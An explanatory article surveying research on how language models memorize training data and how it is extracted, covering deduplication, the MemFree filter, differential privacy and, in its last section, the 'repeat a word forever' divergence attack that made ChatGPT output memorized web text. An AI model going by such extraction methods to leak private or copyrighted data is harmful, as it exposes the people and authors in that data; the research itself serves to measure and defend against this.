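# Daphne Ippolito's research on the memorization and extraction of AI training data

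## Who Ippolito is and how memorization is measured

Daphne Ippolito is a computer scientist who studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of her work concerns memorization, a model's ability to reproduce particular passages or images from its training data. Developers train language models on huge collections of text, most of it copied from the web, that include private people's contact details and copyrighted books. A model that can reproduce such text may expose it to anyone who uses the model.

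Ippolito is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. According to Schmidt Sciences' profile page, *Daphne Ippolito*, she worked on Google's PaLM and Gemma language models and received her doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania in 2022. MIT's 2021 biography, also titled *Daphne Ippolito*, lists her advisers as Chris Callison-Burch at Pennsylvania and Douglas Eck at Google. Her papers about memorization are joint work, often with Nicholas Carlini, Katherine Lee, Florian Tramèr, Matthew Jagielski and Chiyuan Zhang, most of them Google researchers.

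### The GPT-2 study

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues published the first large extraction study, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, in 2020. They attacked GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. Its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Ippolito is not one of the paper's twelve authors, but they thank her in the acknowledgements for comments on an early version.

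The team had GPT-2 generate 600,000 passages and then looked for those it assigned a suspiciously high probability. High probability alone was a poor guide, since GPT-2 also assigns it to the numbers from 1 to 100 or a phrase repeated many times. So the team compared GPT-2's score with a second measure, such as how well the ordinary compression program zlib compressed the passage. Text that GPT-2 predicts well but zlib compresses badly is a good candidate for memorization. The researchers checked 1,800 candidates by web search and, with OpenAI's help, against the training data, and confirmed that 604 were memorized. These included news stories, software licences, and the name, address and phone number of a private individual. One passage contained the usernames of six people in a chat that appeared in a single training document.

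The figure of 604 covers only what one attack found in a small, hand-checked sample, so it is a poor estimate of how much GPT-2 had memorized in total. To measure the total, researchers need to test a model on text they know it was trained on.

### What counts as memorized

A language model handles text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each token in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. Training raises the probability of the tokens that actually come next in the training text. Some memorization is therefore part of the task, because a model with a perfect score would correctly predict every next token in its training data.

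To generate text, the model also needs a rule for choosing the next token from the candidates. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output. Most systems in everyday use choose partly at random, so their answers to the same prompt can vary.

The standard test splits a training passage into a prefix and a continuation, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether greedy decoding produces the exact continuation. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which Ippolito co-wrote, illustrates the test with the sentence "My phone number is 555-6789". If that sentence is in the training data and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the model has memorized it. Later papers call this discoverable memorization. An exact copy, usually of at least 50 tokens, is called verbatim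 memorization.

This test requires the training text, which outsiders usually don't have. Extractable memorization is training data that someone without access to the training set can make a model produce, using any prompt. The phone number would qualify if someone who had never seen the sentence found a prompt that made the model print the number.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared the two definitions in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, the study that extracted data from ChatGPT. They treated discoverable memorization as an upper bound on what an attacker could recover, and the yield of actual attacks as a lower bound. The bounds were far apart. Tests with true prefixes suggested that many models memorize roughly 1% of their training data, while the attack on GPT-2 had confirmed about 600 passages. They found that most of the gap came from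 the difficulty of checking outputs, because attacks had been producing far more training data than anyone could verify by hand.

They justified the 50-token rule by comparing a large training set with news articles written after it was created. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe.

Neither definition settles why the model produces a passage. It may have seen the text ten thousand times, or once, or it may be finishing a pattern that any competent model could finish. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, asked what the model would have done had one particular document been missing from its training. For a document x, they define

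mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

where accuracy is the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly from the true tokens before them. Training a fresh pair of models for each document would be hopelessly expensive. The team instead trained 400 small models for each of three datasets, each model on a random quarter of about two million documents. Any one document then fell inside the training data of roughly 100 models and outside that of the other 300, and the same 400 models served for every document.

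Counterfactual memorization scores were highest for unusual text, such as pages in capital letters, tables and mixtures of languages. One all-capitals press release scored 0.65, a report about a suspended Texas student 0.28, and a stock-options notice written from a template 0.04. Repeated text scored lower. Among about 38,000 documents with near-duplicates, the correlation between the number of near-duplicates and the score was −0.39. When a passage appears in the data a thousand times, removing one copy changes almost nothing, because models trained without that copy are still trained on the others.

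The greedy test gives the opposite result, as the 2022 study showed, because it measures something different. Repeated text matters when the concern is what a model will recite, but the counterfactual score is more informative about details that only one document contains. But Zhang and colleagues used models of about 112 million parameters and passed over the data 60 times, far more than is usual for large models. Training a large model hundreds of times is impractical, so the 2022 study used the greedy test.

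### The 2022 scaling study

Carlini, Lee, Ippolito and their co-authors studied what increases memorization. They chose GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters, because its training data, an 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public. Testing every passage in the Pile would have taken more than 30 years on a single graphics processor, so they tested samples.

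The team's main sample deliberately overrepresents repeated text, because a plain random sample of the Pile would contain almost nothing that recurs hundreds of times. They grouped passages by length, from 50 to 500 tokens, and by number of occurrences, such as six to eight or 724 to 861, then took 1,000 from each group, for a total of about 500,000. They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens (about 25 words) of each passage and counted a success only if it produced those 50 exactly.

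Three things raised the success rate, each along a nearly straight line when plotted against a logarithm:

- **Model size.** A tenfold larger model completed 19 percentage points more of the passages.
- **Repetition.** Models seldom completed passages that occur only a few times, and completed highly repeated ones far more often.
- **Context.** The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

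The last result matters to anyone who audits a model, because a model can memorize a passage but reproduce it only when the prompt is long enough. A test with short prompts will miss such a passage.

These percentages don't apply to the Pile as a whole, because the sample over-represents repeated text. To get an overall figure, the team drew a second sample uniformly at random. Given 950 tokens of context, the largest GPT-Neo model completed 7% of these passages and the smallest completed 4%. The team cautiously estimated that the largest model can reproduce at least 1% of the Pile.

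Larger models are also better at predicting text they have never seen, which could explain why measured memorization rises with model size. As a control, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, a model trained on a different collection of text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the lopsided sample, against 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger GPT-2 models did not show the same growth. GPT-2's correct completions were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. The 1% estimate already allows for such predictable text, since it counts only text that the largest GPT-Neo model could complete and the largest GPT-2 could not.

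A single greedy attempt also misses some memorized text. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from the model Pythia 12B. Greedy decoding follows a training passage for 36 tokens, then meets one where the true token is only the second most probable, takes the wrong branch and never returns. Under random sampling the same model produces the whole 50-token continuation 16.2% of the time. If q is the chance of success on one attempt, the number of attempts n needed to see the passage at least once with probability p is

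n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

When q is 16.2%, 17 attempts give a 95% chance of producing the passage at least once. Someone trying to extract a credit card number could make 17 attempts, yet this passage counts as not memorized under the greedy test. Discoverable memorization measured with that test is therefore not a true upper bound on what can be extracted.

The 2022 team also tested other model families, where the three trends held less consistently. Google's T5 models learn by filling in blanks, so the team counted a passage as memorized if the model restored every missing token. Larger T5 models again memorized more, but at rates an order of magnitude lower. T5 memorized 3.5% of passages repeated 100 times, compared with 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model of about the same size. Repetition had an irregular effect. Passages that occur 138 to 158 times were memorized more often than those that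 occur 159 to 196 times, apparently because many in the less frequent group were mostly blank space and easy to predict.

The OPT models, which were trained on a deduplicated dataset that overlaps with the Pile, showed nearly the same trends, but only a tiny fraction as strong. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorized less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. The cause might be careful data preparation or the difference between the two datasets, but the team could not tell which without OPT's training data. The figure of 19 points per tenfold increase in model size therefore applies to GPT-Neo on one chosen sample, not to language models in general.

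Later comparisons support this. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that memorization rises almost log-linearly with model size across several open model families, but that rates vary considerably between families and more capable models do not always memorize more. The effect of size itself seems well supported. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that the amount a model can memorize grows in proportion to its parameter count, and that larger models memorize faster even when the training sequences have no statistical structure. Such sequences offer nothing to generalize from, so better prediction cannot explain the effect.

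### Random insertion

The T5 result exposes a weakness in the finding on repetition. Passages in the Pile don't recur at random. Licences and website boilerplate recur because of the kind of text they are, and they are also formulaic, which may itself make them easier to memorize. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) removed this confound experimentally in *Hubble*. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For some models, they added book passages, biographies and test questions to the training data, randomly assigning each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They compared these models with otherwise identical ones trained without the insertions.

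More copies produced more memorization, and the larger model needed fewer of them. The same insertions were memorized less strongly in models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion, so memorization depends on how often a passage appears relative to the rest of the training data. In a set of 1-billion-parameter models, passages inserted only during the first quarter of training were no longer memorized in the final model, while passages inserted only in the last quarter were memorized more strongly than passages spread throughout. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend that developers dilute sensitive text in a larger corpus and place it early in training.

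Both recommendations need some care. The experiment held the inserted text fixed while the corpus grew, but a developer who gathers five times as much of the web may gather more copies of the same sensitive page. The timing runs used only the smaller model. The results also depended on how memorization was measured. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus assigned measurably higher probability to Wikipedia passages inserted four times, but a test of exact reproduction detected no memorization until there were 16 copies.

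### Memorization or good guessing

A model sometimes produces training text because the text is predictable. The 2022 team made an early, informal attempt to measure how often this happens by testing the same text on GPT-2 as a control. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) address the question formally. They use one model and run the same test on training passages and on closely matched passages that the model cannot have seen.

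One test of OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data are public, used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before the end of its training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after it. Each prompt was 50 tokens long. When the model had to match only the next 10 tokens, it completed 7.54% of the training passages, but the rate expected for unseen passages was 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent memorization was not evidence of memorization. When it had to match the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

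This justifies the 50-token convention for encyclopedia prose. But GPT-2 scored 6% on the repetitive 2022 sample at the same length, so formulaic text still needs a control.

The same comparison works with probabilities in place of a yes or no. Score each of N unseen passages by the probability the model assigns to its continuation, then score the training passage in the same way. The quantity

(1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

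is small only when almost no unseen passage does as well. If a researcher claims memorization only when it falls below, say, 0.1%, the chance of a false claim about an unseen passage is at most 0.1%, provided the two sets really are alike. The rule also disposes of an old embarrassment. A model told to repeat a sentence will repeat it, which on a loose definition makes every sentence "extractable". Carlini, Tramèr and their co-authors had simply excluded such prompts in 2020. Under a matched comparison they need no special treatment, because the model repeats unseen sentences just as readily.

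Applied to whole books, the method shows that a model can memorize much more text than an attacker could extract in practice. Cooper and colleagues paired books in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and practically none of *Killer Instinct*. But the probability threshold for unseen prose was so low, between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹ depending on the book, that much of the memorized text would never appear in practice. An attacker sending a thousand queries a second would need about seven times the age of the universe to extract a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. Within 100,000 attempts, an attacker could extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim.

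Cooper and colleagues therefore propose counting text as extractably memorized only if it passes the matched comparison and a realistic number of attempts will almost certainly produce it. This is stricter than the 2023 definition, which requires only that some prompt produce the text.

### Invented events

Matched passages are hard to find for old or famous works, and even a new book may quote an old one. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), with Ippolito as the last of five authors, generated unseen text instead. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to invent 100 events, with people and places, and to write them up as news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other ordinary web genres, along with questions about the facts. They then continued training several Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% web text.

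Before this training, the models completed almost none of the invented documents, and they never learned to complete the ones held back from training. After enough repetition, they reproduced the documents they trained on word for word. For this material, exact completion is therefore a reliable sign that the model was trained on the document.

The dataset also separates verbatim memorization from learning a fact, which the team tested with multiple-choice questions. Models fitted the structured lists of invented facts fastest and almost perfectly, but training on these lists improved their answers least. Training on the same events told in several styles improved them much more. A model can thus reproduce a passage word for word but answer questions about it poorly, or the other way around.

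It is harder to tell what the models had learned in the second case. Their scores rose almost as much on questions about invented events that the team had kept out of training. Some of the gain must therefore have come from learning the general style of the fictional documents, and the experiment could not separate that from knowledge of the facts.

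## Removing duplicates and blocking exact copies

Models memorize repeated text most readily, so one defence is deduplication, which means removing the repeats before training. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) tried this on four English datasets in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. One was C4, a collection of 360 million web documents. C4's creators had already removed repeated paragraphs, but the team found a 61-word sentence about wedding designs that still occurs 61,036 times.

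The team built two tools, one for exact repeats and one for near-identical documents. According to the paper's contributions statement, Carlini wrote the first and ran its experiments. Andrew Nystrom wrote the code for the second, and Ippolito ran it on the datasets.

### Finding exact repeats

Comparing every passage in C4 with every other would take far too long. The team instead joined all the documents into one long sequence and built a suffix array, which is an alphabetical index of every ending of that sequence. The word "banana" has six endings, which sort as follows:

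| Starting position | Ending |
|---|---|
| 6 | a |
| 4 | ana |
| 2 | anana |
| 1 | banana |
| 5 | na |
| 3 | nana |

The suffix array is the column of positions, 6 4 2 1 5 3. If a string occurs twice, two of the endings begin with it, and sorting places them side by side. Here "ana" begins the endings at positions 4 and 2, so a single pass down the list, comparing each entry with the next, finds the repeat. In the real datasets, the team looked for neighbouring endings that share their first 50 tokens. They then cut the shared passage from one document and kept the rest of that document. The time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

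### Finding near-identical documents

Exact matching works poorly on pages that a computer has generated from a template. C4 contains advertisements for flights, for example, that differ only in their cities, countries and dates. To catch such pages, the second tool treats each document as the set of all five-word sequences in it and measures the overlap between two sets, A and B, with the Jaccard index:

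J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index, J, is the number of sequences found in both documents divided by the number found in either. A page of 100 words normally has 96 different five-word sequences. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the old and new versions share 91 sequences out of 101, and J is 0.90. Four changes spread across the page lower J to 0.66.

Calculating J for every pair would again take too long, so the team estimated it with a method called MinHash. A hash function turns each five-word sequence into an arbitrary number, always the same one for the same sequence. MinHash keeps only the smallest numbers as the document's signature, and documents with similar text tend to have similar signatures. With the team's signatures of 9,000 numbers, the chance of flagging a pair is

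1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The chance of flagging a pair is 99.5% when J is 0.8 but only 30% when J is 0.7. The method would miss the 100-word page with four changes about nine times in ten. For each flagged pair, the team also counted the edits needed to turn one document into the other, and treated the two as duplicates only if they were more than 80% similar by that measure.

The near-duplicate search flagged 3% of the documents in C4 and almost 14% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. One group in C4 contained 250,933 near-identical pages. The exact search flagged more text, about 7% of the tokens in C4 and 19% of those in RealNews.

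### What deduplication achieved

The team trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version. Each model generated 100,000 passages without a prompt. The table shows the share of generated tokens that were part of a passage of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data.

| Training data | After one pass over the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
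| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-identical documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Exact repeats removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After one training pass over the data, deduplication had cut copying by a factor of 10 to 14. After two passes, the factor fell to between 6 and 9, perhaps because the second pass repeats the data.

Removing duplicates did not make the models worse at predicting text in general. On documents with no duplicates in C4, all the models scored about the same, and the one trained without exact repeats did better on Wikipedia. The models trained on deduplicated data did worse only on test documents that had near-copies in the original training data. About 4.6% of C4's test documents had such copies, so memorization had been raising models' usual scores.

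Lee and colleagues did not test tasks that depend on recalling text, such as answering factual questions without a source. They also warned that attributions often recur across documents, so deduplication could remove them while leaving the content they credit. Nor does deduplication protect a password or medical record that appears only once. Still, the benefits were large and required modest resources, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, describes deduplication as standard practice.

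### Copies that deduplication misses

In their 2022 scaling study, Carlini and colleagues gave the same three models true prefixes from C4. Among passages repeated fewer than 35 times in the original dataset, the model trained on that dataset completed 3.6%, and the model trained without exact repeats completed 1.2%. Removing duplicates helped with passages repeated up to about 100 times, but not with the most heavily repeated ones, which are the most likely to leak. The team suspected that some copies had remained, since any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes is imperfect and people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a duplicate.

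Later work makes this explanation plausible. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a search of the Pile for "fuzzy duplicates", which are copies with small differences. Of the sequences that occur exactly 32 times, 10% also had more than 32 fuzzy duplicates, and the search could miss fuzzy duplicates but not overcount them. According to *Merlin* (2026), a paper about deduplication software, the main result of that work is that a fuzzy duplicate adds about 0.8 times as much memorization as an exact one. At that rate, a developer who cut 32 exact copies to one but left 32 fuzzy copies would still have the equivalent of almost 27 exact copies.

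The developers of the Pythia models released versions trained on the original Pile and on a deduplicated Pile. When Nasr and colleagues attacked both in their 2023 extraction study, the deduplicated models produced copied text slightly more often. At 1.4 billion parameters the share of copied tokens was 0.578%, against 0.453% for the original, and at 6.9 billion it was 0.596% against 0.548%. The estimated number of different passages an attacker could extract fell by about 5% for the smaller model and hardly changed for the larger one. The researchers concluded that Pythia's deduplication had been too coarse to help much, but they could not explain why the rate of copying went up.

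### MemFree decoding

Deduplication cannot guarantee that a model won't copy, so a developer may also want to block copies as the model generates text. The simplest way is to check each finished answer and generate another if it matches the training data. But when a model assigns a very high probability to a memorized passage, it may produce that passage on every attempt.

Ippolito proposed checking each token instead. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, called the method MemFree decoding. It works as follows:

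1. The model proposes its most probable next token.
2. The filter joins that token to the nine before it and looks up the 10-token sequence in an index of the training data.
3. If the sequence is in the index, the filter rules out the token and the model proposes its next choice.
4. If not, the model adds the token to its output and moves on.

The index has to be small and fast, so the team used a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a sequence, several hash functions each pick a position in the row, and the program sets those bits to 1. To look up a sequence, the program checks the same positions. If any bit is still 0, nobody stored the sequence. If all are 1, it is probably there, although other sequences may have set those bits by chance. A Bloom filter therefore never misses a stored sequence but sometimes gives a false alarm. For a false-alarm rate f, the number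 of bits needed per stored sequence is

−ln(f) / (ln 2)²

At the team's false-positive rate of 1%, the filter needs about 9.6 bits per sequence, however long the sequence is. They saved more space by storing only sequences that recur in the training data, since models rarely memorize the others. Their filter for the 800-gigabyte Pile took up 1.6 gigabytes, compared with the 40.5 gigabytes needed to store every 10-token sequence.

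The team tested the filter on passages from the Pile. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model reproduced more than 12,000 of them exactly without the filter and four with it. Those four each occur fewer than 10 times in the Pile, so they were not in the index. Most outputs needed fewer than five changes, and 10,000 lookups took a twentieth of a second.

The filter also blocks harmless text, including "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog". To estimate how often this happens, the team checked the reference answers for standard language tasks. In one set of scientific paper summaries, 87% contained at least one sequence the filter would block, although it would block only 1.4% of all their 10-token sequences. The filter blocks a larger share of text in languages other than English because GPT-Neo's vocabulary splits their words into many tokens, so a few ordinary words can fill the 10-token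 window. In one Russian task, it would have blocked 43% of the sequences.

### Copies with small changes

MemFree blocks exact 10-token matches with the training data, but a model can still reproduce a passage almost word for word. Suppose the prompt is the start of a training passage and the model has memorized the next 50 tokens. The filter blocks the first of these because it would complete a 10-token match with the end of the prompt, so the model substitutes another token, perhaps "&" for "and". The next nine memorized tokens all pass, because every 10-token window ending on one of them includes the substitute. The filter then blocks the eleventh token, and the pattern repeats. The model changes tokens 1, 11, 21, 31 and 41 and reproduces the other 45 exactly.

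A reader would call this a copy. The team's term is approximate memorization: output that a reader would recognise as a copy although some words, spellings or spaces differ. To count it automatically they used BLEU, a score from research on machine translation that runs from 0 to 1. BLEU takes the share of single tokens in the output that match the true text, does the same for runs of two, three and four tokens, and averages the four shares by multiplying them and taking the fourth root. For the example above, the score is

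(45/50 × 40/49 × 35/48 × 30/47)^(1/4) ≈ 0.76

The team counted any output scoring above 0.75 as approximately memorized, so this one counts even though it passes the filter. When they applied the threshold to GPT-Neo without the filter, they found up to twice as much memorization as with the exact test.

They chose the 0.75 threshold by looking at examples, and they cautioned that it could count too much or too little text as memorized. Every output they inspected above the threshold was clearly memorized, but so were some below it. The threshold also doesn't measure whether the copied text matters, and many of the near-copies that got past MemFree were lists of numbers.

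GitHub's commercial programming assistant, Copilot, had the same weakness. Its optional filter blocked suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code, but Ippolito and colleagues found that it missed copies in a different style, such as code with renamed variables. Copilot also produced some slightly altered copies without being asked to change the style. The team sent the paper to researchers at GitHub and OpenAI before submitting it for publication.

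Ippolito ran similar tests on OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, using well-known texts. A newer version of GPT-3 closely reproduced the continuation of 30 of 42 open-source licences, and of 25 when the prompt was all in lower case. A filter for exact copies would need to cover every such variation.

*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) reports tests of MemFree with a window of six tokens and notes that shorter windows block more copying but lower the quality of the text. The paper's own method, BloomScrub, uses a Bloom filter to find long quotations in a finished answer and has a language model rewrite them, up to five times. This changes the wording of the whole quotation, whereas MemFree may change only one token in ten.

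Measurements of memorization have also begun to include near-copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) introduces a way to estimate how likely a model is to produce a near-copy using less computation, and reports substantially more memorization than exact matching finds. Cooper and colleagues also don't count a passage as unseen text if it differs only slightly from one in the training set, because the model has in effect been trained on it.

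### Differential privacy

MemFree leaves the memorized text inside the model. Differential privacy acts during training and limits how much any one record can change the result. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record, and let M be the training procedure, which involves some randomness. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

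When ε and δ are small, the trained model is much the same whether or not a given record was in the data, so it can reveal little about that record. Developers achieve this by capping each example's influence on every model update and then adding random noise.

The noise makes models worse, and in 2022 Ippolito and colleagues reported that no leading large language model used the technique. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way from the start. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives ε as at most 2 and δ as about one in ten billion. Google's researchers ran the standard prefix test on about a million training samples, with prompts and continuations of 50 tokens each. They found no continuations that matched the training text exactly or came within a 10% edit distance of it. Every earlier Gemma model they tested had shown some memorization.

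Each protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and Google counted repeated sequences as separate records. If a sequence appears k times, the ε for all its copies together can be up to k times as large. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. Seven copies could raise ε from 2 to 14 and the factor e^ε from about 7 to 1.2 million, which is hardly a limit. Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in Google's announcement that the model essentially cannot supply a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. Differential privacy therefore protects rare text, which deduplication cannot help with, but still depends on deduplication to protect repeated text.

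In 2026 Diwan, Wang and Alabi argued in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that Google's test had missed the text most at risk, because a uniform sample of a huge dataset consists mostly of passages that occur once, which models rarely memorize. They tested about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a model trained on similar data without differential privacy. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8%.

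These results are consistent with the formal guarantee, as Diwan and colleagues acknowledge. They had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not confirm that it contained the passages. They also ran no comparison with unseen text to show how many passages a model could guess. Gemma 2 2B is twice VaultGemma's size, which would make it memorize more in any case. But the study shows that Google's finding of no detectable memorization should not be extended to text that is common on the web.

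The protection also considerably reduced the model's ability. VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, against 40% for Google's unprotected Gemma 3 1B. Google likened its overall performance to that of unprotected models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also reports lower factual accuracy, with VaultGemma averaging 39.5% on science topics and Gemma 3 1B averaging 50.4%. Some of the gap may be due to VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 design and training recipe.

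### Partial memorization

Tests that compare a whole continuation with the original can miss memorized text, even when they allow for small differences, because one wrong token can change everything the model generates after it. *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (Chen and Shokri, 2026) avoids this problem by giving the model the true preceding text at every step and counting how often its top prediction for the next token is wrong.

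They tested the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on the last 10 tokens of passages from seven parts of the Pile. It predicted all 10 correctly for 10.5% of the passages and missed one or two for another 18.7%. Someone who could correct those errors would recover the whole ending. Chen and Shokri recovered some of these endings by comparing the model's probabilities with those of a much smaller model and choosing tokens to which the larger model gave unusually high probabilities in comparison. An attacker would need access to those probabilities, which some commercial services provide for the most likely tokens.

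The paper overstates the result by describing the remaining 89.5% of passages as partially memorized, because that group includes endings where the model got most of the tokens wrong. The test is also only ten tokens long, and Cooper and colleagues found that some apparent memorization at that length is just successful prediction without memorization. Ordinary prediction produces near-misses even more easily, so the 18.7% is a better measure of how many endings an attacker could easily recover than of how many the model has memorized.

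## Extracting training data from ChatGPT and image generators

Most of the measurements so far start with known or suspected training text, which someone attacking a commercial model usually lacks. The attacker must find prompts that make the model produce training data, then prove that the output is training data. In their 2023 study, Nasr and colleagues addressed proof first, using models whose training data anyone can search.

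### Matching output against the web

The team prompted nine open models, including GPT-Neo and Pythia, with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia until each had generated a billion tokens. They then used a suffix array to search the training data automatically for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. Each model yielded between 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token strings. The GPT-2 study, which used much the same attack, had confirmed only 604 passages.

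The team also compared this attack with the standard prefix test, using passages from the Pile that earlier researchers had tested on the largest GPT-Neo model. Random prompts recovered 35% of the passages that the model had completed when given their true prefixes. The random prompts also recovered 618 passages that the prefix test had missed, or 11% of all the passages found by either method. The researchers suspected that greedy decoding caused these misses, but they still considered the prefix test a useful guide to what an attacker could recover.

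Companies such as OpenAI keep their training data secret, so the team needed a substitute to search. They merged four public collections of text, mostly from the web, into a 9-terabyte dataset. They split its 45-terabyte index into 32 parts that a single machine could load one at a time. Building and searching the index took three weeks.

This method gives a lower bound on copying, because it misses text copied from any page outside the 9-terabyte dataset. It also complicates comparisons between models. Mistral 7B produced 13 times as many different matching strings as Falcon 7B, a model of similar size and accuracy. Part of that gap could arise because the dataset is more similar to Mistral's training data than to Falcon's, although the researchers thought the gap was too large for this to explain all of it.

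### Estimating the total

The number of memorized strings that researchers find depends on how much text they generate. At first, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model produced new memorized strings faster than the largest GPT-Neo model, but it slowed down sooner and GPT-Neo overtook it. A short test can therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. In the mark-and-recapture method, they catch and mark N fish, put them back, later catch K fish, and count the L fish that have marks. If every fish is equally easy to catch, the lake contains about NK/L fish.

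Mark and recapture can underestimate the number of memorized strings because some appear in a model's output more often than others. Suppose a model has memorized 100 strings that appear in every large batch of output, and 10,000 others that each have a 1% chance of appearing in a batch. Two batches will each contain about 200 memorized strings and have about 101 in common. Mark and recapture gives 200 × 200 / 101, or about 396 strings, when the true number is 10,100. The estimate is low because the same 100 strings appear in both batches, which makes it look as if there are few others left to find.

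The team used Good-Turing estimation instead, which takes account of how often each string has appeared. In its simplest form, the chance that the next memorized string will be new is

(number of strings seen exactly once) / (number of strings seen, counting repeats)

In the example, the two batches contain 400 strings, including repeats, and 198 of them appeared only once. The formula correctly predicts that about half of the next batch will be new. To look further ahead, the team simulated the next string, updated the counts and repeated this many times.

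Good-Turing estimates are still too low when the sample is small. The method projected about 3.6 million different memorized strings for the largest GPT-Neo model, based on a billion tokens of its output. When the team generated 500 times as much text, they found more than 30 million.

### Why ChatGPT looked safe

ChatGPT is an aligned model, meaning that after it learned from raw text, its developers trained it to behave as a helpful assistant and refuse some requests. The team tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a version that OpenAI sold to programmers. It treats a user's text as one side of a conversation, so it tends to reply to a snippet of Wikipedia instead of continuing it. It may also decline to continue.

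When the team gave ChatGPT random snippets of text to continue, only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it generated were part of copied 50-token strings. The figure was at least 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model not built for conversation. ChatGPT had apparently either memorized very little or learned not to reproduce what it had memorized.

The team then asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever. It wrote the word several hundred times and then drifted into unrelated text. They called this divergence. Much of the text was nonsense, but some of it came word for word from the web. Copied text made up about 3% of tokens, 150 times the rate with the ordinary prompts.

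The team extracted more than 10,000 different passages for $200 in fees. The longest, a website's terms of service, was more than 4,000 characters long. Others included all of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", the abstract of a paper in *Nature* and a Bitcoin address, which is a random string that no model could produce by chance.

Cooper and colleagues have since shown that some extraction methods produce misleading results. They optimized a prompt to make Llama 2 13B output a specific remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training. This problem hardly applies to the ChatGPT attack, because its prompts only asked the model to repeat a word and were not tailored to any passage.

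### Why repetition worked

The attack worked only with words that are a single token in the model's vocabulary, and some of these worked much better than others. "Company" produced more than 164 times as much training data as "know".

The researchers' explanation is that developers join training documents together with a special marker between them, and the model learns to ignore whatever came before the marker. A long run of one token may have a similar effect, making ChatGPT disregard the conversation and begin a new document, as it did when learning from raw web text.

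They tested part of this idea on LLaMA 7B, an open model whose internals they could examine. As a token repeated, the model's internal representation of it became increasingly similar to that of the token marking the start of a document. Random prompts did not have this effect. But LLaMA 7B did not produce training data when it diverged, so the experiment supports the explanation for the change of topic but does not explain why ChatGPT copied so much. The team speculated that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on the same data many times.

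### Personal data and missed copies

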